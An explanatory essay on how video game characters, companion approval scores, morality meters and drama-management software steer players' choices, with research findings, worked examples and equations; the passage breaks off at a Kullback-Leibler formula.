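# How game characters and systems steer players, and what this shows about AI influence

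## What game characters do and how designers learn to steer players

Video games have many characters that no player controls, and systems that set how strong the next enemy is, when a hint appears and what reward a player gets for logging in tomorrow. Designers use many of these characters and systems to steer players. Steering means any deliberate design that makes a chosen behaviour more likely, and the word implies neither approval nor blame. For example, a companion who objects to stealing can make theft a little less likely, and a lamp over one of two doors can draw players through it. Game studios have practised and measured steering for more than twenty years, and chatbots and AI characters now use some of the same methods.

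### Non-player characters

The term non-player character, or NPC, comes from tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a referee called the gamemaster speaks for everyone the players meet. In a video game, the software does that job. The survey *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) lists pets, allies, enemies, merchants, bystanders and quest givers (characters who hand out tasks) as NPC roles, and adds that an NPC's goal is never to win. Even enemies are there to provide a good fight. In *Game AI as Storytelling*, Riedl, Thue and Bulitko describe developers who deliberately weaken computer opponents, for instance by making them delay an attack until the player is ready.

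Players read these roles quickly. In *Cues and insinuations*, Warpefelt (2015) showed 213 players pictures of 27 NPCs from four games and asked what each character was for. Their answers were similar, though never unanimous. They took a figure beside a counter for a shopkeeper and masked, identical figures for enemies. They thought a distinctive character with a visible face probably had a quest to offer. Many had learned these conventions from earlier games, so an artist who gives a stranger a visible face makes the player more likely to walk over and talk.

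A companion is an NPC who accompanies the player for much of a game. It may be a guide, like the fairy Navi in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, or an ally, like the boy Atreus in *God of War*, who shoots arrows on command. In some games, the player's actions can lead a companion to become a love interest or fall out with the player's character. In *Exploring the Design of Companions in Video Games*, Bouquet, Mäkelä and Schmidt (2021) consider companions the NPCs with the most influence on a player's experience, because they are nearly always present. This is a judgement about design and doesn't establish how much any particular companion changes what players do.

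### Why designers steer

Players get lost, miss the story, grow bored and quit. They also find ways of playing that work but are dull. Davis, Steury and Pagulayan give an example in *A survey method for assessing perceptions of a game*. The designers of the shooter *Halo: Combat Evolved* had built one mission for fighting at close range, but novices in test sessions shot the enemies from far away with assault rifles. They could finish the mission that way, but the designers thought they were missing the fun.

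The mark in the middle of the screen, which shows where the gun points, normally turned red over an enemy to signal that a shot would hit. Without adding an instruction, the designers made it turn red only when the player was closer, and they made enemies run for cover when someone fired from a distance. In follow-up tests, players moved closer to enemies. They also seemed to enjoy the game more, although Davis and colleagues call that evidence anecdotal.

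Studios also steer players because branching stories are expensive to write. Riedl and colleagues point out that the material a studio must write at least doubles at every point where a story branches, while each player sees only one branch. Ten two-way choices whose branches never rejoin would need 1,024 storylines. Most studios can't afford that, so they write a handful and guide players towards those.

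How a game earns money affects how much its studio needs people to keep playing. A studio that sells a game for a fixed price gets its revenue before the player starts. A free-to-play game costs nothing to start and earns from in-game purchases and advertising, so someone who leaves after ten minutes has brought in almost nothing. The studio's whole income therefore depends on people continuing to play, though studios that charge up front also track this, according to *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025), a guide for game makers.

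### How designers find out what works

The oldest method is the playtest, in which designers watch people play part of a game and then change the design. *Valve's "Secret Weapon"*, a GMTK newsletter article on game design, gives an example from *Portal*, a puzzle game in which players make linked holes in walls. If players keep killing themselves while trying to redirect bouncing balls of energy, the designers can allow holes only on walls high above the player's head.

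Valve, the studio that made *Portal*, ran these sessions strictly. In *Valve's Design Process for Creating Half-Life 2*, Speyrer and Jacobson (2006) tell designers to bring in outsiders, give them no hints and answer none of their questions, since players at home will have nobody to ask. The team built about fifteen minutes of rough game, tested it, and used the results to plan the next week's work. They felt they were finished when the sessions were no longer painful to watch.

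In the talk *Valve's Approach to Playtesting*, Ambinder (2009), the company's experimental psychologist, warns that an observer's presence can change how people play, that thinking aloud interferes with the game, and that people often don't know why they did what they did. Microsoft's researchers avoided some of these problems by testing larger groups. Davis and colleagues describe sessions of 25 to 35 players who each play alone for about an hour and then answer standard questions, so the team can compare one version of a game with the next. In one test of the combat game *Brute Force*, players found the second mission too long and too restricting. The team shortened it and moved later missions forward, and the next group rated the new order more fun.

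Recorded play data covers far more people. The game logs every death, every purchase and the time each level takes, and designers can map where players die. Ambinder values these records for their objectivity but notes that averages hide extreme cases and that the data lack context. A cluster of deaths on a staircase might mean that the staircase is unfair, or that players like to fight there.

To learn whether a change to a game *causes* players to behave differently, studios compare two versions in what is often called an A/B test. The software randomly assigns each new player to version A or version B. With enough players, the two groups will be alike in age, skill and patience, so a difference in their behaviour larger than chance would produce must come from the version. According to Runge, before launch studios mostly rely on small tests where they watch people play, and they turn to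 large randomised tests once a game has an audience.

The results can contradict reasonable intuitions, such as the belief that tutorials keep new players. In *The Impact of Tutorials on Games of Varying Complexity*, Andersen, O'Rourke and colleagues randomly assigned more than 45,000 players to eight versions of the opening instructions in three games. Tutorials raised playing time by as much as 29% in *Foldit*, a complicated game about folding proteins, but made no significant difference in the two simpler games.

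### Engagement, retention and churn

An A/B test compares versions on a metric, usually one that is easy to record. UC Santa Cruz's *Testing Methods*, a guide to research on players, says studios use play data chiefly to monitor these metrics, along with revenue per daily user.

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, usually measured in time, sessions or rounds. Andersen and colleagues counted levels completed, minutes played (leaving out long idle periods) and how often each player came back. Retention is the share of users who still use the product after a given time. If 1,000 people install a game on a Monday and 200 of them play it the following Monday, its seven-day retention is 20%.

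Churn, the opposite of retention, is when a user leaves for good. Few players announce that they have quit a game, so companies choose a period of inactivity and count anyone inactive for longer as gone. Shops have the same problem, and *ChurnNet* (2026) reports retail cut-offs of three, six and twelve months, as well as others that depend on how often the customer used to buy. Two studios can therefore publish very different churn figures for equally loyal players.

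All three quantities describe behaviour. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that retention is observable but does not measure enjoyment directly. A player may come back every evening because they enjoy the game or because a reward expires at midnight.

Short tests can also overstate an intervention's effect, because players try new things just because they are new. Runge therefore advises studios to keep a longer-term holdout group of randomly chosen users who do not receive the intervention, so that its effect can be measured against them. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) explains that online services often keep a standing group of users who never receive new features. If a feature raises playing time by 5% in its first week but the gap to the holdout group has closed after three months, the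 early increase came from players' curiosity about the new feature.

### Four parts of a steering system

You can describe most steering by what the system observes, what it infers about the player, what it changes, and its objective, which is the quantity someone built or trained it to increase.

Take a temple with a locked door and a puzzle that opens it. An old priest stands nearby. After the player has failed three times, the priest remarks that the statues all face the same way. The rule behind the remark might be this short:

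```
if failed_attempts >= 3 and not hint_given:
    play_line("Odd, how the statues all face the same way.")
    hint_given = true
```

The system tracks only the number of failed attempts. No line of the code mentions being stuck, but the designer chose the number three on the assumption that a player who has failed that often is stuck. That assumption can be wrong, since some people fail three times while cheerfully trying things out. The system steers the player with a line of dialogue.

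The designer's objective is also missing from the code. The designer may want more people to get through the door, fewer to give up, or players to feel clever. A good hint may not do all of this at once. O'Rourke, Ballweber and Popović (2014) tested this in *Hint Systems May Negatively Impact Performance in Educational Games*, using *Refraction*, a puzzle game that teaches fractions. They compared four kinds of hint with no hints at all, with 10,000 players in each group. Some players found hints in bottles in the level, while others earned them from a friendly robot. Some hints identified the right pieces, and others were only helpful questions.

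Every kind of hint slightly lowered performance. Players without hints won 89.45% of the introductory levels they started, against 88.52% for those with bottles and 87.84% for those with the robot. Players with the robot stayed longer than those with bottles, a median of 192 seconds against 178. They also seem to have stayed longer than players without hints, though that result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. A designer who wanted players to win more should therefore have left the hints out, though there was some reason to keep the robot if the goal was playing time. The differences are too small for a playtest with thirty people to have revealed them. They also don't settle the case of the priest, who speaks up unasked, because players in *Refraction* had to open each hint themselves.

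Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026) found a larger split between two objectives in *What Can I Do for You*, a study in which 24 people played a virtual-reality puzzle with an AI-driven companion. Players reported the lowest workload in the version where the companion solved the whole puzzle alone, but they also reported less enjoyment, less challenge and less sense of acting for themselves.

Some steering lacks one of the four parts. For example, the aiming mark in *Halo* responds to distance, but not to any inference about the player.

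### Rules written by hand and choices made by an algorithm

A designer wrote the priest's rule by hand to steer players, choosing the number of failures and the line the priest says. Every player who fails three times hears the same words, and any colleague who opens the file can see why. Most game characters still work this way. Zhang and colleagues note that NPCs in real-time games remain largely scripted or rule-based, partly because systems that learn are hard to train and deploy across different games.

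A studio could instead let an algorithm choose. The studio would supply a set of options (a hint after one failure, a hint after five, a joke, an easier puzzle, nothing) and a number to raise, such as the share of players who return the next day. The algorithm tries the options on different players, records who comes back, and gradually favours what has worked best for players with similar histories. It might take into account the time of day and past spending as well as failures. It might also calculate an explicit figure, such as a 40% chance that a player is about to quit. Luo and colleagues cover research on predicting this kind of departure, known as churn.

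An outsider can read the rule in the handwritten version, but only the designer knows the objective. The optimised version needs a written objective because the algorithm must have a number to increase, but the rule it learns may be spread over thousands of values, which makes it hard to read. If jokes bring back people who play late at night, the priest will joke with them, perhaps without anyone at the studio knowing.

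What such a system achieves depends on the number it is set to maximise. Riedl and colleagues propose software that watches a player, models that player's preferences and searches for the sequence of events the player would enjoy most. But software can't log enjoyment directly, whereas it can log whether a player returns. Outside games, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, trained its recommendation system to bring people back to pictures they had saved. In a two-month randomised comparison with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited pictures rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. A playtest could not realistically detect an effect that small, but it is valuable to a company with that many users.

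Characters that run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold open-ended conversation, mix the two approaches, since a person writes the instructions and the model composes the lines. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026) prints the instructions for one such game companion. Under these instructions, the companion should share hints, keep a helpful, respectful and honest tone, and keep the conversation engaging, "drawing players further into the immersive world" of the game. Anyone with access to the file can read these aims in ordinary English, but the instructions don't specify which aim takes priority when a player says it is late and asks whether to stop.

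## How companion approval scores shape players' choices

Unlike the priest in the temple, who only gives a hint after three failures, companions in role-playing games often have an approval score, a number that records how much they like the player's character. The idea goes back to the first edition of *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which players could hire fellow adventurers and the referee measured their loyalty with secret dice rolls, according to The Strong National Museum of Play's *NPCs are having a moment*. Video games replace most of that luck with a record of what the player has said and done, so players can learn what earns approval and choose accordingly.

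### From a reply to a consequence

*Baldur's Gate 3*, a fantasy game from Larian Studios, shows players more about companion approval than most games do. For each reply the player can give, the designers decide which companions' scores will change and by how much. *Approval*, a page on the player-maintained bg3.wiki, lists the usual changes as 1, 5 or 10 points, up or down, for small, medium and large matters. When the player picks a reply, the software checks which companions are close enough to count as witnesses and adjusts their scores. A companion who is far away doesn't react, but a dead one nearby still can. A notice in the corner of the screen then shows who approved or disapproved.

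The approval score matters because the game checks it against thresholds. Companions need a certain score to begin or continue a romance, and some scenes in their personal stories also require one. A high score can also make a companion easier to persuade. A companion warns the player at −20 and again at −40, and at −50 leaves for good with whatever they are wearing. This gives a player who has given a companion the best armour an extra reason to stay on good terms. Some thresholds don't match the categories the player sees. For example, a scene can require a score of 10 even though the game describes both 9 and 10 as neutral.

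Designers can steer players by changing approval thresholds as well as the points players earn. When *Baldur's Gate 3* came out, companions such as the wizard Gale declared their feelings surprisingly early. The game's director, Swen Vincke, explained in TechRadar's *Baldur's Gate 3 companions were so forward at launch* that the approval thresholds had been set too low by mistake. Raising a threshold makes players work longer for the same romance without requiring new dialogue.

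### When a threshold decides the answer

Suppose a player travels with three companions, Mara, Odo and Pell, whose approval scores are 38, 12 and −5. A romance with Mara becomes available when her score reaches 40. The group has caught a young deserter, and the player must either let him go or hand him back to the army. Letting him go raises Mara's score by 3, lowers Odo's by 1 and leaves Pell's unchanged. Handing him over changes no scores.

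| Companion | Score now | If the player lets him go | If the player hands him over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 38 | 41 (romance opens) | 38 |
| Odo | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Pell | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Losing one point with Odo has no effect, because his score is far from any threshold. Gaining three points with Mara unlocks a romance. A player who thinks deserters should face trial, but who has spent twenty hours getting to know Mara, now has a good reason, unrelated to desertion, to let this one go.

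A player may want to hand over a deserter when letting him go would earn the approval needed to open a companion's romance. If approval matters to this player only for what it unlocks, they will let him go whenever they want the romance more than they want to hand him over. A player with firm views on desertion may still hand him over, but one with a mild preference probably won't, and a record of their choices would make them look lenient.

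The same three points would have had much less effect if Mara's approval had been 30, since 33 opens nothing, or 45, since the romance would already be open. The value of *g* also depends on what the player expects to happen later. If Mara will probably approve of something else within the hour, handing over the deserter only delays the romance. If this is the last conversation before the final battle, the player may lose the romance by doing so. Players rarely know how many chances remain, so a cautious player may treat every conversation as the last.

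Thresholds at the bottom of the scale work the same way. If Odo stood at −49 and would leave at −50, losing one point with him could easily outweigh Mara's three. The writer of the scene can't know which players will arrive with Mara at 38 or Odo at −49, so chance largely decides which players feel the strongest pressure.

### Four games and the problem of flattery

*Dragon Age: Origins*, which BioWare released in 2009, gives players good reasons to please every companion. High approval unlocks conversations and improves companions' abilities, according to TheGamer's *Dragon Age Origins companion approval guide*, while very low approval can drive a companion away. In GameBanshee's *Dragon Age* interview, a developer confirmed that killing the mages in a tower wins the approval of the witch Morrigan, who wants them dead, and that her approval makes her fight better.

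Pleasing every companion is difficult because they disagree. Destructoid's *Keep your friends close* gives the example of being kind to a priest, which wins approval from Leliana, a former nun, but alienates Morrigan, whom the church has persecuted.

The game also lets players buy approval with gifts. Scores run from −100 to 100. According to Gamer Guides, a walkthrough site, a gift is worth 5 points, plus 5 if the companion likes it, minus 1 for every earlier gift, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10. The gain is halved if the companion's score is below zero. Ten gifts that the companion likes would therefore add 55 points (10 + 9 + 8 + ... + 1), enough to take a score from 0 to the middle of the "warm" range without a single agreeable conversation. According to the same site, the score stops at 74 until the player completes the companion's personal quest or starts a romance. Destructoid's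 writer still objected that a bottle of drink could make up for the gravest offence, and that the game came close to treating kindness as a way to manipulate people.

David Gaider, the lead writer, had similar doubts. He said in GameBanshee's *Dragon Age II Interview* that good approval had brought side quests and other benefits while bad approval brought nothing, which pushed players to "game" the dialogue. *Dragon Age II* therefore rewards both ends of the scale. A player who supports a companion's beliefs builds friendship, and one who consistently opposes them builds rivalry. Either can lead to new scenes, special abilities and romance. The lead designer, Mike Laidlaw, told Destructoid that he wanted to spare players from agreeing with someone just because "I like them as my healer".

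This removes the reason to flatter, but it gives players a reason to be consistent. Someone who honestly agrees with a companion about half the time will make slow progress towards either end of the scale. Parreno (2015) reports in *Dragon Age 2 Writer David Gaider Explains The Game's Idiosyncrasies* that Gaider remained proud of the system but later regretted that BioWare hadn't explained it well enough. Some fans understood it only when they replayed the game. Players who took rivalry for failure presumably kept flattering their companions.

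*Baldur's Gate 3* measures each companion's approval of the player on a single scale, where higher is better. The game penalizes at least one shortcut, since a player who casts a charm spell on a companion loses 10 approval points with them when the spell wears off. But higher approval can make companions easier to persuade, so a player can agree with a companion about many small things and then persuade them on a large one.

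Obsidian's *Avowed* (2025) has no companion approval score. Its game director, Carrie Patel, explained in 80 Level's *Companions in Avowed Won't Ditch You Since There's No "Approval System"* that the team didn't want players to feel they had to choose the "right" options to keep their companions. Much of the conversation with companions at camp is also optional, according to Insider Gaming. Even so, Xbox Wire's *How Avowed Lets You Choose Your Own Adventure with Incredible Freedom* (2025) describes choices that affect how companions feel about the player and whether they stay. A game can attach a consequence like that to one important decision without keeping a running total. The player then has no reason to watch every small remark and can't make up for a betrayal with compliments.

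### Why players want approval

A player who lets the deserter go might want the abilities that come with Mara's friendship, or fear missing part of the story. They might also want Mara to think well of them, or have grown fond of her and want her to be happy. In most games the same reply serves all of these motives, so the choice alone doesn't show why the player made it.

A studio could separate them by randomly assigning players to versions in which approval brings no combat bonus, approval unlocks no scenes, or Mara still objects aloud but the software keeps no score. The last version matters because a companion's objections may influence players even without a score. An essay on Game Developer describes a scene in *Dragon Age: Origins* in which a demon has possessed a nobleman's son, and killing the boy is the quickest solution. The companion Alistair is close to the family, so his presence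 makes the player think about the boy's death as a loss to a friend, which could change the decision even if it had no effect on approval.

No such experiment on approval scores seems to have been published. Wright and Denisova (2024) describe empirical research on these systems as limited in *It's a terrible choice to make but also a necessary one*, and Burgess notes a similar lack of research on emotional attachment to NPCs. The evidence on motives therefore comes mostly from interviews, surveys and designers' opinions.

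The wish to be liked appears most clearly in Wright and Denisova's study, which combined 30 survey responses with 11 interviews. The interviewees watched a scene from *Detroit: Become Human* in which Connor, an android detective, must decide whether to shoot an android suspect in front of his human partner, Hank. If the player spares her, a notice shows that Hank approves. One interviewee was evenly split on whether to shoot, but made the choice because "a 100% of me wants Hank to be my friend". Another had harmed someone in *The Wolf Among Us* to please a character called Snow. These are only a few people's explanations of their own choices.

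Designers disagree about how much the material rewards matter. In Kill Screen's *David Gaider* interview, Gaider acknowledged that raising approval unlocks abilities, but said that building the relationship was mostly meant to be its own reward. He told Khan (2012) the same about emotional engagement in general. Chris Avellone, who wrote companions for several role-playing games, put usefulness first. In Obsidian's blog post *Project*, he warned that players will drop a companion who can't help in a fight. He also advised writers to have companions "ego-stroke" the player, since nobody wants to explore a dungeon with someone who only complains. If he is right, writers can't use disapproval very often, because players will respond to a companion's repeated objections by leaving that companion at camp, where the objections no longer affect them.

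The evidence that players fear losing content is anecdotal. One of Wright and Denisova's interviewees disliked games in which bad choices close off parts of the story, because this made choosing more stressful. A player writing about *Dragon Age* in GamesBeat recalled feeling that one wrong remark could end a friendship permanently. That feeling could come from attachment to the companion as easily as from a wish to see every scene.

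For *Real feelings for virtual people*, Coulson, Barnett and colleagues surveyed 74 players of *Dragon Age: Origins* about its ten companions. For one companion, 45% of the ratings were the highest available, "Adore or Love". Players also rated the companions higher for usefulness than for friendliness or looks, which fits Avellone's advice. But the researchers recruited through fan forums and gaming guilds, and participants chose which companions to rate, about four each on average. People who love a character are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about him. The survey was also correlational and didn't ask whether players had changed a decision for a companion's sake, so it shows that players can become strongly attached to companions, but not how that attachment affects their choices.

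Whitfield's more recent thesis, *It's Dangerous to Go Alone* (2026), comes closer to an experiment. She used a purpose-built game to study different degrees of companion presence and attachment. However, the thesis concerns social and emotional outcomes, such as loneliness, rather than moral decisions.

### Experiments with a morality meter

Researchers have tested the morality meter, which resembles an approval score but rates the player's character as good or evil. A group at Macquarie University in Australia commissioned its own game, *The Great Fire*, so that it could change the meter without changing the story. The player is Frankie, an usher in a 1940s cinema whom a murderous psychopath draws into a series of life-or-death decisions. The eight main choices include whether to steal from a sleeping man, whether to kick a harmless dog, and whether to kill Frankie's boss to save three strangers.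 In the versions with a meter, a label such as "+15 Good" or "+15 Evil" appears on nearly every option before the player chooses.

The researchers could then swap the labels, so that kicking the dog counted as good. *The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the meter with no meter. Players generally ignored the meter when the right choice was obvious. When the right choice was unclear, the meter could influence them, and its influence was stronger if its other labels had matched their own sense of right and wrong. About 10% of players stole the money regardless of the label, according to *Good vs evil* (Thwaites, 2023), the university's account of the research.

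In *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames*, Formosa, Ryan and colleagues (2021) compared 89 players. Those with sensible labels made more conventionally moral choices than those with swapped labels. Even in this fairly small sample, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand such comparisons.

The team also tried replacing the meter with the percentage of earlier players who had picked each option. *The Great Fire*, a summary of the project by Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023), reports that this had much the same effect. Players followed the majority when the decision was morally ambiguous.

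If companions' approval works like this, it should matter most when a player is undecided, as the interviewee who wanted Hank's friendship was, and should rarely persuade a kind player to be cruel. The comparison needs care, though, because the label in *The Great Fire* appears before the choice, while approval notices usually appear after it. The meter gives a verdict on what is right, whereas Hank's approval is one character's opinion, and some of Wright and Denisova's interviewees preferred it for that reason. An approval score can also open a romance or make the player lose a healer, which might sway players where a label wouldn't.

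Formosa and colleagues also interviewed 25 players in small groups, after randomly assigning them to sensible or swapped labels. The players' explanations suggest that fondness for a character can affect a moral choice without any score. Several players spared Frankie's boss because he was nice, or because they knew him and not the three strangers. Liking or knowing a character came up in 11 of the 13 groups. But every player met the same pleasant boss, so the interviews can't show how many would have killed a nastier one.

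Statistics from commercial games are even harder to interpret. Formosa and colleagues cite figures for *Mass Effect 3*, in which 64.5% of players took the virtuous "paragon" path and 35.5% the ruthless "renegade" one. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show whether the game's companions or its morality system influenced that choice. Players of *The Great Fire* tended to behave well even without a morality meter.

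### Showing or hiding the number

*Dragon Age: Origins* displays each companion's approval score in a menu. According to Farnworth and Peers in *Approval*, the later *Dragon Age: Inquisition* hides the number and shows messages such as "Slightly Approves" (1 point) or "Approves" (5 points). In *Baldur's Gate 3*, players using a mouse can look up the exact score, while those on a console see only a broad category.

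Gaider told Kill Screen that players needed an approval bar because games couldn't reproduce well the faces and gestures people read in real life. He also wanted some uncertainty to remain, so that even a devoted companion would seem like a real person. If the score is fully hidden, a companion may also leave when the player had no idea anything was wrong. The two warnings in *Baldur's Gate 3* reduce that risk without revealing the number.

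Players can start to pursue a visible number for its own sake. Formosa and colleagues found that 31.7% of their players' remarks about the morality meter described treating it as a score, compared with 21.3% that described using it as a moral guide, 24.3% ignoring it and 22.8% rejecting it. One player had 75 points when choosing between the boss and the three strangers, and noticed that the 15 points for sparing the boss would bring the total "so close to a hundred". This is like the deserter example, but in a real game, and nothing in the player's account suggests that reaching 100 would bring any other reward.

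In the comments under Avellone's post, one reader admitted to always chasing the highest score with every companion and asked Obsidian to hide the numbers. Another enjoyed the feeling of slowly earning someone's trust, but also thought players shouldn't see them. Comments from a few enthusiasts can't show how common either reaction is.

Hiding the number makes flattery harder but doesn't prevent it. A player can save the game, try a reply, read the notice and reload if the companion disapproves. Fans have also published the values, sometimes after extracting them from the game's files. Farnworth and Peers list the effects of many replies on Cole, a companion in *Inquisition*. Anyone who keeps that list open knows the points before choosing, much like the players of *The Great Fire*.

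Even without a guide, players learn what each companion likes. Gaider expects them to notice that Alistair sometimes enjoys a joke and sometimes pulls away when the conversation gets too personal, and that Morrigan reacts differently to the same remarks. He compares this to getting to know someone in real life. The same knowledge lets a player tell each companion what they want to hear, and because the game records only the reply, it can't detect whether the player means it.

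Larian could hide the exact approval numbers from a random half of *Baldur's Gate 3* mouse players and see whether those who still have them agree with their companions more often. Comparing mouse players with console players, who don't see exact numbers, would give a much less clear answer, because people choose their own equipment and the two groups may differ in other ways.

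## How characters and story software guide players toward planned events

An approval score gives players a reason to care which reply they choose, but most guidance in games is meant to get them to the next room, the right lever or the scene the writers have prepared. Companion characters provide much of this guidance through where they stand and what they say. In some experimental games, software tracks the whole story and determines when a character should step in, and researchers have tested whether these interventions change what players choose.

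### Looks, steps and spoken hints

Players tend to watch their companions, and designers can use that to direct where players look. In *BioShock Infinite* (2013), the companion Elizabeth often runs ahead, so a player who keeps her in view is already facing the way the designers want. During fights she offers ammunition she has found, and pressing a button to catch it turns the player's view towards her. In *Half-Life 2: Episode One* (2006), Alyx, an ally with a gun but no torch, follows the player through dark passages full of zombies. She shoots what the player lights up, so the player learns to keep the beam on the nearest zombie and let her fire.

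*We are in control*, a designer's essay in Game Developer, says that players already want to move forward and that the designer's job is to shape their path. It adds that ideally "the player shouldn't even know".

A glance or a few steps is easy to miss, so designers often add speech and make it more explicit the longer the player goes without progress. Suppose the player has to cross a flooded mill by freezing its water wheel and climbing over it. The companion's help might come in three stages:

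| Time without progress | What the companion does | What the player still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Walks to the wheel and looks up at it | That the wheel matters, and how to use it |
| 2 minutes | "We could climb that if it stopped turning." | How to stop the wheel |
| 5 minutes | "Freeze the wheel, then climb." | Nothing |

The difficult part is choosing how long the companion should wait before giving the answer. Suppose that out of 100 players, 60 cross the mill within two minutes, another 25 would cross it unaided within five, and the last 15 would never cross it without help. If the companion gives the answer after two minutes, 40 players hear it, including 25 who would soon have found it themselves. If the companion waits five minutes, only the 15 who need the answer hear it, but they have been stuck for three minutes longer. No single delay suits both groups, and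 time without progress is as rough a sign of being stuck as the priest's three failures.

Many players and reviewers of *God of War Ragnarök* (2022) were irritated that Atreus and the game's other companions often explained a puzzle while players were still looking round the room. With a help button, the game doesn't need to infer when a player is stuck. But some players won't press it, and the hints they ask for can still fail to help them, as in *Refraction*.

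### Software that follows the whole story

A designer can write hints for a mill by hand because only a few things can happen there. Hints are much harder to write for a mystery with dozens of clues that players can find in almost any order. A character who points the player towards the library needs to know whether the player has already been there, whether the librarian is still alive and whether the big revelation has come too early. Roberts and Isbell explain in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management* that early story games handled this with an exhaustive set of local triggers, and that this approach does not scale.

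Researchers therefore turned to the drama manager, software that watches a story game and intervenes to bring about events the author wants. It works with a list of plot points, the events that matter to the story. *A Globally Optimal Algorithm for TTD-MDPs* (Bhat, Roberts and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a safe hidden behind a book. The player may enter the room, examine the furniture and search the shelves before moving the right book, but the drama manager registers only that the player has found the safe. It also needs rules about order, since the player can't open the safe before finding the key.

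The drama manager can then intervene to cause a plot point, for instance by having a character start a conversation. It can also deny one, such as by locking a door, or hint at one, which makes it more likely without forcing it. To hint at the safe, a character might start talking to the player and let slip where it is.

To choose among these, the software needs an estimate of how players respond. Roberts and Isbell's survey describes one common scheme, in which each plot point that could come next has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all of them. A hint multiplies the weight of one plot point by a fixed number. If three plot points each have a weight of 1, each has a one-in-three chance of coming next. A hint that triples the weight of one raises its chance to 60% and lowers each of the others to 20%.

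The last part is a description of what the author wants, often a formula that scores complete stories. It might give points for events that happen near each other or in an order where one motivates the next. In *Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management in Interactive Fiction*, Nelson, Mateas and colleagues describe a game that reports each plot point to a drama manager as it occurs. The drama manager uses such a formula to find the intervention with the highest expected score, given what the player is likely to do, and sends it back to the game.

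Interventions differ in how much choice they leave the player. If the author wants the player to enter a building, the software could block every other street. Roberts and Isbell suggest that it might instead play sounds inside the building to make the player curious. Their survey also covers a system by Magerko and Laird that can make the player's pistol jam if they try to shoot a character the author needs later. The player will probably blame bad luck, although the software has overridden their choice.

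The survey lists "invisibility" among ten desirable properties of a drama manager, meaning that the software should not appear overly manipulative to the player. It also lists player autonomy, which it says is in tension with the author's control. A jammed pistol can hide the manipulation well but leave the player less autonomy than an open refusal would, because a player who knew the character couldn't die might stop trying and do something else.

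### Assigning a probability to each story

A drama manager that always pursues the highest score can end up producing the same story again and again. That is a poor result for a game that people might play twice. Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs*, changed the objective. In their model the author assigns a probability to each complete path through the story, and the software chooses interventions so that, over many plays, each path turns up about as often as the author wants. ("MDP" stands for Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making a series of choices when their results are uncertain.)

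The central equation describes one step of a story:

```
p(t') = p(t) × Σₐ π(a|t) × P(t'|a,t)
```

- *t* is the story so far, as a list of the events that have happened, in order.
- *t'* is the same story with one more event added.
- *p(t)* and *p(t')* are the shares of all plays that pass through *t* and *t'*.
- *a* is an intervention, and doing nothing counts as one.
- *π(a|t)* is the probability that the software picks intervention *a* after the story *t*. The software controls only this part, and its values must add up to 1.
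- *P(t'|a,t)* is the probability that the next event turns *t* into *t'* if the software picks *a*. This part describes the players.
- *Σₐ* is an instruction to add up the results for all the available interventions.

Suppose a party reaches a fork, where one path crosses a marsh and the other follows a road. If a scout in the party urges the player to take the marsh, 80% of players do so. If she keeps quiet, 40% do. The author wants 70% of the players who reach the fork to cross the marsh. Let *x* be the share of plays in which the scout speaks up:

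```
0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.70
              0.40x = 0.30
                  x = 0.75
```

The scout should therefore urge players toward the marsh in 75% of plays. Each time a player reaches the fork, the software in effect decides at random, with those odds, whether the scout speaks.

We can also use these numbers to work out how many decisions the scout changes. If her advice never puts anyone off crossing, 40 players in every 100 would cross the marsh anyway, 20 would take the road whatever she said, and 40 would cross only if she urged them to. She speaks to three quarters of those last 40, so 30 players in every 100 cross the marsh because of her. Nobody can tell which 30, since each player sees only one version of the conversation.

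Now suppose the author wants 90%. The same equation gives *x* = 1.25, which is impossible because the scout can't speak up in more than 100% of plays. If she always urges the marsh, 80% of players will go, and if she never does, 40% will, so the author can only achieve targets from 40% to 80%. Roberts and colleagues prove that, in general, an exact solution is impossible if every available intervention leaves an event less likely than the target, or if every one leaves it more likely.

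The author could reach 90% by adding a landslide that blocks the road and forces everyone to take the marsh. Using the landslide in half of all plays and the scout's urging in the other half would give 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%. But half of the players would then have no choice at the fork. An ambitious target can thus lead an author to close off alternatives instead of persuading players, even if nobody set out to do that.

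### From endings back to the first choice

In a longer story, the author sets probabilities for the complete stories, and the software works backwards to the probability of each step. Suppose that crossing the marsh leads either to a witch or to a gang of smugglers, and that the author wants players to meet the witch in 50% of all plays, meet the smugglers in 20% and take the road instead in 30%. Players should then cross the marsh in 70% of plays, the sum of its two stories. Of the players already in the marsh, 50 out of 70, or about 71%, should meet the witch.

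If the available hints can bring only 60% of those players to the witch, the software will fall short of the author's target. Players will reach the witch in 42% of plays (0.70 × 60%) and the smugglers in 28%. A weak hint late in a story therefore limits what the author can achieve, even when the first choice goes as planned.

The original method of Roberts and colleagues used a shortcut for impossible targets. For the 90% target at the fork, solving the equation gives a scout who urges in 125% of plays and stays silent in −25%. The shortcut replaces the negative number with zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, so the scout always urges. This is the best she can do with only two interventions, but Bhat and colleagues show that with three or more, the shortcut can miss the closest available result.

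They replaced it with a method that minimises a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

```
D = Σ p(τ) × log( p(τ) / q(τ) )
```

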